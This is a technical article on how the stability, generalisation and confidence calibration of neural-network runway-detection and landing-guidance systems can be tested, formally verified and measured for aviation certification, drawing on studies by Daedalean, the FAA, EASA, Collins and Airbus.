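In their hazard analysis, Paul and colleagues list "robustness failure" as a separate type of failure, in which ordinary noise or a slight tilt, absent from the training data, leads the network to give a wrong steering correction. A filter in front of the network is supposed to block images unlike the training data, so the network gives no output for them. A robustness failure is harder to catch because the image passes the filter and the network gives a plausible but wrong correction.

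### Training the network again

All of these measures compare predictions from one trained model. Developers can also test whether the training procedure is stable by training the network again and comparing the results. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. Both depend on a seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, so changing the seed leads to different trained weights. Using a different sample of training flights also changes the weights. According to Durand and colleagues, a 2020 report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean calls consistency under changes to the training data "algorithm robustness" and consistency under changes to the input "model robustness".

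To measure stability, a team might train five networks with different seeds and five on different samples of flights, then compare their accuracy and their individual predictions. Two networks that are each right on 95 of the same 100 images might make the same five mistakes, or they might make entirely different mistakes and so disagree on ten images.

Durand and colleagues record the seeds, data, code and hardware of every training run so that they can repeat it exactly, but repeating a run doesn't show how different the model would have been with another seed. They argue that certification needs only the finished network and the test data, and that keeping the other training records is good internal practice. That is reasonable for a single fixed model, since only that model will fly, but less convincing when developers retrain after finding a weakness. The new network may have the same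 accuracy but still fail on images that the old one got right, so developers have to repeat the stability tests.

Stable training also limits the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error on training data and the error on new data. If replacing any one training example changes the error on any image by at most $\beta$, the average gap is at most $\beta$.

### What a generalisation bound states

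A test on sampled images is useful only if its results hold for images outside the sample. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a joint study by Daedalean and the FAA, define the in-sample error $E_{\mathrm{in}}$ as the model's average error on its training data. The out-of-sample error $E_{\mathrm{out}}$ is its expected error over all the images it could receive, weighted by how likely they are. A generalisation bound limits the gap between the two:

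$$P\left(E_{\mathrm{out}} - E_{\mathrm{in}} < \varepsilon\right) > 1 - \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the error rate on new images exceeds the error rate on training images by less than two percentage points for more than 95% of the training sets that could have been drawn at random. The 95% is a share of possible training sets, not the probability that the next landing will succeed.

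A simple bound of this type applies when a team chooses one model from $M$ candidates and measures its error rate on $n$ independent images:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The test set of Durand and colleagues has 3,488 images. For one model that is already fixed ($M = 1$), the formula gives 0.021 at $\delta = 0.05$, or about two percentage points. If a team uses 4,067 validation images to choose among 20 trained networks, the bound is 0.027, which is also small enough to be useful.

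The same formula gives a useless bound when applied to the training data. Training can produce any network that the weights can represent. A fairly small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln M$ is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, $\varepsilon$ is about 10.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but rules out no error rate. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would take more than a billion images.

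The bound is this loose because it has to cover every possible setting of the weights, including those that only memorise the training images. Real training often finds settings that do far better on new images. Researchers have derived tighter bounds from properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. However, EASA's *MLEAP* (2024), a study by Airbus Protect and two partners, warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so the model that scores best on such a measure could do worse on new images.

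The formula also assumes that the images are independent and come from the conditions of use. The 3,488 test images come from only nine flights, and frames from one flight share the same weather, light and runways. The images therefore carry less information than 3,488 separate approaches would, and the real uncertainty is larger than two percentage points. A bound on the average error also does not show whether the model gives two neighbouring images the same answer.

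### Landing trials in Florida

Balduzzi and colleagues flight-tested a complete landing-guidance system. A 12.3-megapixel camera takes six images per second. One network detects runways, and conventional software tracks the selected runway. A second network takes a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around it and outputs six numbers that describe its geometry. Conventional software converts these into the aircraft's pose, using the runway's width from a database, and a filter smooths the successive estimates. The system operates in daylight, with visibility of at least 4 km, at a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway.

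On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with FAA staff on board made two flights near the Atlantic coast of Florida. The study's summary gives the number of approaches as 18, but its appendix lists 20. The developers had trained the networks on images of only some of the runways.

| Runway | Earlier approaches used in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | Good guidance, with brief losses of the runway in sharp turns |
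| Sebastian 23 | 2 | Guidance at dusk, starting closer to the runway as the light faded |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | Good guidance on a steep approach by day, none in low light |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | Good guidance on two approaches, none on two others |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | Good guidance despite glare from the sun |

The failures had different causes. In the sharp turns, the prototype computer was so slow that the runway detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds, and the software had to estimate the runway's position in between. A stability test of the networks on still images would have missed this problem. On the two failed approaches at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. It reported very high uncertainty and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The FAA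 pilots also noted that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see.

The trials show that the system could guide an aircraft towards runways absent from its training data, which supports the claim that it generalises. They are weaker evidence of stability. The runway, the light and the manoeuvres all changed together, so the flights do not isolate the effect of any one. The only reference for the aircraft's position was GPS, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 m. The team had also switched off the system's unfinished detector for unusual images. About 20 approaches can reveal types of failure but are too few to establish a low failure rate.

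### Searching a simulator for failures

A simulator can provide many more approaches, but if failures are rare, most randomly sampled approaches will not produce one. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical verifier that uses the results so far to choose the next test. They applied it to a network that detects runways, varying the approach angle from 1° to 7° and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and counted a missed runway as a failure.

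After each round, the verifier fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the chance of failure at untested settings and how uncertain that estimate is. It then selects three new settings:

- one where the estimate is very uncertain
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure
- one inside a predicted failure region, with preference for settings that are common in operation

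The boundary is where the detector is unstable, because a slight change in angle or distance turns a detected runway into a missed one. Finally, the verifier covers the whole range with a grid of 500 by 500 settings and estimates the failure probability:

$$\hat{p}_{\mathrm{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is how likely setting $x_i$ is on a real approach, and $g(x_i)$ is 1 if the fitted model predicts a failure at $x_i$ and 0 otherwise.

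In 333 rounds, the verifier tested 999 images and found 571 failures. The estimated failure probability was much lower, at 0.0058, because the verifier was designed to search for failures, while the estimate weights each setting by how likely it is on a real approach. Random sampling of normal approaches would have found about six failures in 999 images. The runway detector's true failure probability is unknown, but Moss and colleagues also tried the method on three mathematical problems with known answers, and its estimates were within 1% of the true probability.

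Durand and colleagues used the verifier in a full certification argument. Their network had a precision score of 0.89 out of 1 for boxes and 0.99 for corners on the validation images, and their example requirement was at most one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. When they stopped the verifier after 33 rounds, the estimated failure rate was again 0.0058, which is 58 times the permitted rate. A detector can score well on average and still fall far short of a safety requirement. The two papers use different distributions of angle and distance, so the matching figures do not independently confirm a single failure rate.

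They suggest several responses to such a result. The developers could improve the network in the regions where it fails, without seeing the failed test images. They could also activate the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which would meet the requirement in this example. The network would still be as unstable at longer distances, but the system would not use it there. The developers could also fly some of the simulated approaches to check the simulator against reality.

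The estimate depends heavily on the assumed mix of approaches. Moss and colleagues say data from real flights would make it more realistic. The estimate also counts only missed runways as failures, so a detection with one corner far out of place counts as a success.

Both applications vary only two conditions, and each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to test. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), which validates networks that predict stresses in aircraft structures, points out that the amount of data needed to cover a range of inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten settings for each condition, two conditions make 100 combinations, and adding roll angle, time of day, visibility and runway raises the total to a million.

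## The case for proving stability mathematically

Sampled tests leave almost all possible images unchecked. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Even if each number could only go up or down by one step, the image would have $2^{196{,}608}$ versions, a figure with about 59,000 digits. Some researchers therefore want developers to use formal verification, which means proving that a model is stable on every image in a stated region.

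According to the University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, formal verification provides irrefutable evidence that a model has a mathematically specified property. If the model lacks the property, the tools typically produce a counterexample (an input that violates the property), which developers can use to improve the data or the model.

In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) describes work at Collins Aerospace in which he and two colleagues used a solver, Marabou, to analyse a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. The network uses the positions of the two aircraft rather than images, which would require far more inputs and make proofs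 much harder.

### A formal definition of local stability

Local stability is stability around one input $x$. For a model $f$ with numerical outputs, such as the positions of runway corners, it means that

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \Rightarrow \quad \|f(x') - f(x)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x'$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change in any single number. If no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no output may change by more than $\delta$. For a model that predicts a class, every such $x'$ must receive the same class as $x$. Both conditions only compare predictions, so a model can meet them even if its prediction at $x$ is wrong.

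Pixel values inside a network usually run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary 8-bit camera divides that range into 255 steps. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1/255 therefore lets every value in the image change independently by up to one camera step.

Verification searches a region of inputs for the worst case. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) lets the inputs vary by 5% and requires each output to stay between a lower limit $l(x)$ and an upper limit $u(x)$. A tool then looks for the largest amount by which any output falls outside its limits. If that amount is zero or less, every output stays within its limits throughout the region. The limits can be at different distances from the prediction, which is useful when an error in one direction is more dangerous.

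### Lipschitz constants and interval bounds

A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how quickly a model's outputs can change:

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L \, \|x' - x\|$$

For example, a single node might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If $a$ and $b$ each change by at most 0.1, then $2a - b$ changes by at most 0.3, so $L$ is 3. At $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ the output is 1.5, and changes of that size keep it between 1.2 and 1.8.

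Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a constant for the whole network. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network's output never changes nearly that fast. If the limit applies to every class score, the predicted class cannot change as long as its score leads the next one by more than $2L\varepsilon$. With a constant as loose as 1,024, this proves stability only for tiny input changes.

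Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With $a$ in [0.9, 1.1] and $b$ in [0.4, 0.6], the steps are:

$$2a \in [1.8,\, 2.2], \qquad -b \in [-0.6,\, -0.4], \qquad 2a - b \in [1.2,\, 1.8]$$

The whole range is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the output lies in [1.2, 1.8]. The range is exact because each variable appears only once.

The expression $a - a$ is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of $a$ as if they could take different values. If the range of $a$ is 0.2 wide, it subtracts the largest possible $a$ from the smallest, and the smallest from the largest, and returns [−0.2, 0.2]. In an image network, every pixel feeds many nodes and later layers combine those nodes again, so this error grows from layer to layer. The final range for a runway corner's position may be wider than the image even if the corner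 hardly moves.

One remedy, used in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), is to keep the formula as well as the range, so that $a - a$ cancels. A linear formula cannot exactly represent a ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative, because the ReLU bends at zero. Methods from the CROWN family enclose it between two straight lines. For an input $z$ between −1 and 1, the ReLU lies between 0 and $(z + 1)/2$. The upper line gives 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0, so these bounds are still too wide, but they are usually much tighter than plain intervals.

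### Exact solvers and randomised smoothing

An exact solver removes the remaining looseness in the bounds by treating the two sides of each node's bend at zero as separate cases. With a side chosen for every node, the network is linear, and the solver can find the true worst output. Thirty nodes whose inputs can cross zero produce more than a billion combinations, so modern solvers split one node at a time, compute bounds for each half, and discard any half the bounds already prove safe. Given enough time, they find either a proof or a counterexample.

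Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. Instead, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common class. If that class wins a share of at least $p$ over all possible noise, and $p$ is above one half, the vote stays the same for every image within a distance

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

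A team can only estimate $p$. Suppose "runway" is the most common class in a few trial runs, and the network then assigns it to all of 135 fresh noisy copies. If $p$ were below 95%, this would happen less than once in 1,000 attempts. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the team can therefore state with 99.9% confidence that $R$ is at least 0.41. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 196,608 values, shifts each one by about a quarter of a camera step. The method works on networks of any size, but the guarantee applies to the vote and not to a single run of the network, so an aircraft would have to classify many noisy copies of every frame.

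| Method | What it provides | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | A limit on how far the outputs can move | Certain if $L$ is a proven upper limit, but often loose |
| Interval or linear bounds | A range that contains every possible output | Certain, but a range that is too wide proves nothing |
| Exact solver | A proof or a counterexample | Certain if the solver finishes |
| Randomised smoothing | A distance within which the majority class stays the same | Probabilistic, because it rests on sampled noise |

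"Certain" here assumes that the verification software has no bugs and accounts for rounding errors.

### The ForMuLA project

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied what such proofs could contribute to certification in a joint project, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), and published the results in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the practical demonstration, which used a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. The network takes sensor readings over time, not images, and maintenance staff use its estimates on the ground.

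*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2024) describes how a Collins team verified such a network. The team wanted to prove stability for all inputs, but to make verification feasible, they replaced this global property with many local ones, each around a point in a test set. They used bounds to prove some of the local properties and simulation to search for counterexamples to others. They left for future work the question of how closely the local properties approximate the global one.

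Collins also supplied other researchers with three versions of the network as test problems, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The robustness properties cover changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 of those inputs, whereas a noise property for an image covers changes to every pixel at once.

EASA concluded that formal methods can assess stability and robustness for several of its certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. In 2023, Cofer similarly thought that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could eventually support even the most critical aircraft functions, but that vision networks could not yet meet the same objectives because they are large and their requirements are hard to state.

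### Proofs for a runway detector

Researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have verified a small runway detector. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) require the overlap ratio between the predicted and true boxes to stay at or above a set minimum for every permitted change to the image. This is a performance property because it compares the prediction with the true box.

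The method first uses an existing verification tool to compute a range for each of the box's four coordinates. It then finds the lowest overlap that any box within those ranges could have. Plain interval rules work badly for this second step because the coordinates appear several times in the overlap formula.

Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels, and three sides of the predicted box are exactly right. The left side may be up to one pixel too far left or right. The area of the predicted box then lies between 90 and 110, and the shared area between 90 and 100. Plain interval rules divide the smallest shared area by the largest total area:

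$$\frac{90}{100 + 110 - 90} = 0.75$$

The shared area is 90 when the box's left side is too far right, but the box's area is 110 when that side is too far left. These cannot both happen at once, and the true minimum overlap is 0.9. Cohen and colleagues proved that the overlap always rises as a coordinate approaches its true value. The lowest overlap is therefore at the ends of the coordinate ranges, so the program only has to check combinations of those endpoints.

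They tested the method on 40 synthetic images of an airport in Reykjavík, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. The network predicts a single box. It has only three ordinary layers and three convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image. The table gives the share of boxes with a proven overlap of at least 0.5 when CROWN supplies the coordinate ranges.

| Change to the image | Size of the change | Plain rules for overlap | Exact rules for overlap |
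|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Independent noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Independent noise | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

When they used plain intervals in the first step instead of CROWN, they could not certify a single box.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an 8-bit camera records brightness in steps of about 0.004. Noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of a step, which is too small for the camera to record, and a brightness change of 0.008 is about two steps. Neighbouring frames of a landing video usually differ by more than two steps, so a proof for one frame rarely covers the next.

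The method also flagged images taken far from the runway. For a brightness change of 0.002, the lowest guaranteed overlap on one approach was 0.34. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as instability at long range, but the guarantee may be low because the bounds on the coordinates are too wide, not because any permitted image produces such a poor box.

Cohen and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 study in which Panagiotis Kouvaros and colleagues verified the next stage's network, which finds the runway's corners. The box detector passed on every image with noise up to 0.0002, but the corner network did so only up to 0.00000001. Cohen and colleagues suggest, as a rough estimate, that the complete system can tolerate noise up to the smaller limit. Even that may be optimistic, because if the noise shifts the box by one pixel, the corner network receives a different crop, which lies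 far outside the region its proof covers.

### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verification tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen tools and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN bounds with case splitting on graphics processors.

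| Network | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Time for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Remaining useful life (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | About 6 minutes on average |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes on average |

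The number of parameters in a network poorly predicts how hard a problem is. Some of the problems for the largest network change only a single pixel, so the region of inputs to check is small.

The competition also includes a simplified version of YOLO, the family of detectors that the Airbus landing system uses. Its input images are 52 by 52 pixels, less than 0.3% as many pixels as the 1024-by-1024 images in the LARD runway collection. The property to be proved only requires at least one of the network's many candidate boxes to find the object with enough confidence, so a landing system that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate could still choose a wrong box.

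For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers he had trained specifically to make proofs easier. He used 10,000 test images per classifier and allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN reached an answer in 95% of the 60,000 cases. The 2,994 unresolved cases would have taken almost 35 days if run one after another.

| Classifier (small photographs) | Permitted change per pixel value | Right on the original image | Right, with proof for the whole region | No answer in time |
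|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The wide network is slightly more accurate than the standard one at 2/255, but fewer of its predictions come with a proof. Training for larger changes also lowers accuracy. The standard network is right on 83.5% of the original images when trained for changes of up to 2/255, but on only 57.2% when trained for changes of up to 8/255. For a landing system, that loss of accuracy could outweigh the benefit of the proofs.

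Verification tools can be wrong. A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, and two sets of problems exist mainly to expose false proofs. Rounding also causes disputes. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the stated region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the network software. A counterexample that depends on a small tolerance in the outputs cannot invalidate another tool's proof.

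### Noise, fog and camera movement

The main objection to these proofs is that they cover small, independent changes to each pixel, which is not how real conditions alter an image. Fog lowers contrast across large areas, and a new viewing angle moves every edge in the picture. A vision model could be proven stable against every kind of tiny noise and still fail to detect the runway in light haze.

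Making $\varepsilon$ large enough to include fog does not solve the problem. A grey image with every value at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every possible image. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the regions around an image with a runway and an image without one therefore both contain this grey image. A model can give the grey image only one answer, so if it classifies the two originals correctly, it cannot be stable on both regions.

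Supporters of formal verification reply that a region can follow a realistic change instead. For brightness, a single number $\alpha$ moves all the pixels together:

$$x' = x + \alpha$$

Cohen and colleagues' results support this approach. With the exact overlap rules, they certified 66.7% of boxes for a brightness change of 0.008, but only 27.8% for independent noise a tenth of that size. Blur can work in the same way if $t$ mixes the sharp image $x$ with a blurred copy $B(x)$:

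$$x' = (1 - t)\,x + t\,B(x)$$

A proof over all $t$ between 0 and 1 would cover every mixture of the two images, but not blur of a different shape, such as the streaks a vibrating camera produces.

Camera movement is harder because it changes the image non-linearly. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) addresses this for simple runway images by encoding an ideal pinhole camera as a ReLU network that draws the runway's lines from the aircraft's position. A verifier can then analyse the camera and landing networks together, over a region of positions instead of pixels. The camera network needs $68q^2$ nodes for each line in an image of $q$ by $q$ pixels, or 17,408 nodes at 16 by 16 pixels and almost 4.5 million at 256 by 256. The images also contain only lines, without ground texture, shadows or weather. Some researchers replace the pinhole camera with a generative network, but they then have to show that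 its images are realistic.

MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP problem set, uses more detailed indoor images that a program projects from a dense three-dimensional map. The camera moves by only about ten micrometres or turns by 0.00025 degrees, whereas the light aircraft in the earlier video example moves six metres between frames. The program calculates the range of values each pixel takes during the camera movement. The verifier treats these ranges as independent, so the region it checks again includes many images that no camera movement could produce.

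Even a proof over realistic changes usually starts from a sampled image. Cohen and colleagues verified regions around 40 images, and Kirov and colleagues around the points in a test set. Cofer treats stability near known data points and generalisation between them as separate requirements, and local proofs address only stability. Almost all the images from a new approach, to an unfamiliar runway or in different light, would lie outside the verified regions.

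## The case for calibrating the model's own confidence

Engineers run stability tests and proofs before a flight, on images they already have. Supporters of calibration want the model to estimate, for every new image, how likely its prediction is to be wrong. A pilot cannot check that estimate during a landing, but engineers can compare thousands of estimates with known outcomes beforehand. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose network has low confidence in its prediction of whether the road ahead is clear. The car can then rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. A landing system can use confidence in the same way, provided the estimate is accurate.

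### Calibration for classes

A model that predicts classes is calibrated if, among all its predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right.

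Few predictions share the same confidence, so a test team sorts them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and computes the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may come from a few images.

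Expected calibration error (ECE) takes this into account by weighting the gap in each bin by the bin's share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \right|$$

Bin $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$. Suppose a runway detector makes 100 predictions at two levels of confidence:

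| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.08. If the landing system discards every prediction with confidence below 0.8, it keeps the 60 in the first row. Their confidence implies three errors, but nine are wrong. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Here it is 0.10.

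### How the bins change the score

If 32 of the 40 predictions at 0.70 had been right instead of 26, the detector would be underconfident by 0.10 in that bin and overconfident by 0.10 in the other, and the ECE would be 0.10. If the team put all 100 predictions into a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.85 and the accuracy 0.83. The ECE would drop to 0.02 because the two errors almost cancel out.

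Bins that are too narrow cause the opposite problem, making a calibrated model look miscalibrated. For example, a calibrated model might make 100 predictions with slightly different confidences, all close to 0.90, and get 90 of them right. If every prediction has its own bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.10 for each right prediction and about 0.90 for each wrong one, so the ECE is about 0.18.

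Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues warn in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that ECE estimates can be strongly biased and that many variants of ECE exist. They used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, whereas Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

Even with sensible bins, a detector can have a good ECE and still be miscalibrated under particular conditions. Suppose it always gives a confidence of 0.90, and is right on 98 of 100 clear images and 82 of 100 hazy ones. Overall it is right 90% of the time and its ECE is zero, but it is overconfident in haze. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, therefore proposes also testing calibration within subgroups of images. This takes more data, because each subgroup needs enough images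 to distinguish a real gap from chance.

### Proper scoring rules

A calibrated model can also be useless for deciding which predictions to reject. Model B from the earlier comparison has a confidence of 0.95 on every prediction and is right 95% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to find the errors. Model A is equally accurate and has a worse ECE of 0.044, even though its confidence separates right predictions (0.97) from wrong ones (0.30).

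The usual reply is to add a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If predictions of a certain kind are right 80% of the time, stating 0.80 gives an expected score of 0.16, stating 0.95 gives 0.18, and stating 0.60 gives 0.20.

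Model A has a Brier score of 0.005 and model B has one of 0.048, so this rule ranks them correctly. Another proper scoring rule is the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the true outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong prediction scores 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95 and 9.2 at 0.9999.

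Proper scoring rules also have a weakness. Klushyn and colleagues point out that a single likelihood figure mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so it may not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A team therefore needs the reliability diagram as well.

### Calibration for runway corners

A runway corner has no right or wrong class, only an error in pixels. A model for such outputs can state a whole probability distribution for each coordinate. Valentin and colleagues call these distributions calibrated if, for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

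$$P(y \le q_\rho) \approx \rho$$

Here $y$ is the true coordinate, and $q_\rho$ is the value below which the model places probability $\rho$. For example, the true corner should lie to the left of the model's 30% point in 30% of images. A 95% range should therefore have 95% coverage, meaning that it contains the true coordinate in 95% of images.

Coverage has the same weakness as ECE, because a model that gives the same range for every image can still have the right coverage. Sharpness is the counterpart of model A's useful confidence, and Valentin and colleagues measure it by the standard deviation of the predicted distributions. Among calibrated models, the one with narrower distributions is more useful.

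Klushyn and colleagues draw an ellipse around each predicted keypoint, compare its stated and actual coverage at many levels, and average the differences. They also group the keypoints by stated uncertainty and compare the stated error size with the actual one in each group. The results below are for the public COCO dataset, in which the keypoints are people's joints and facial features. All three rows use the same network predictions and differ only in the stated uncertainty.

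| Stated distribution | Average coverage error | Relative error in stated size |
|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 0.025 | 0.154 |
| Normal, rescaled | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| Student-t, rescaled | 0.002 | 0.077 |

Rescaling the normal distribution corrected the size of the errors but made coverage worse. Keypoint networks make a few very large mistakes, such as confusing a left knee with a right one, and a normal distribution assigns these almost no probability. The Student-t distribution assigns them more. Klushyn and colleagues trace the large mistakes partly to the training loss, which hardly changes once a keypoint is far off, so training does little to correct it. These mistakes matter for landing because many navigation filters assume normally distributed errors.

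### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

The softmax confidence described at the start needs no extra computation, since the network already produces it. Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, which Minderer and colleagues explain guarantees calibrated confidence only at the lowest possible loss and with unlimited data. With limited data, a large network can classify almost every training image correctly, and it can then reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues observed this effect in a 110-layer network. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its likelihood score on them got worse.

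Temperature scaling corrects this after training. It divides all the class scores by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, setting $T$ to 2 lowers the confidence in "runway" from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the best likelihood on held-out images, which takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. In flight, the method adds one division per class.

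In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time had much higher confidence than accuracy, unlike those of a decade earlier. Overconfidence increased with network depth and width, and with two changes in training practice, though the researchers did not claim to have shown the cause. Temperature scaling worked better than more complicated corrections on most of their image datasets.

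Minderer and colleagues later compared 180 models and found that some of the newest and most accurate, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Neither size nor the amount of training data fully explained the differences between model families, suggesting that a network's design also matters. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, are underconfident on ordinary test images.

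| Network | Images | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 | Guo and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.021 | Hekler and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 0.094 | 0.016 | Hekler and colleagues |

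ConvNeXt is right on 86.2% of the images. If it is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is only about 77%. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but a landing system with a fixed confidence threshold would reject many correct predictions.

An engineer therefore cannot assume that a new network is overconfident, or that results on everyday photographs apply to another field. On four collections of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Calibration needs to be measured on runway images specifically. A temperature fitted in ordinary conditions can also make calibration worse when conditions change severely.

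### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because of noise in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty, or a lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty can arise when a distant runway corner covers less than a pixel or haze hides it, and more training images would not reveal exactly where the corner is. Epistemic uncertainty can arise when the training images include no snow-covered runways, and adding such images would reduce it.

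A network can learn to predict the noise. Besides each coordinate, it outputs a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training minimises

$$\frac{(y - \hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

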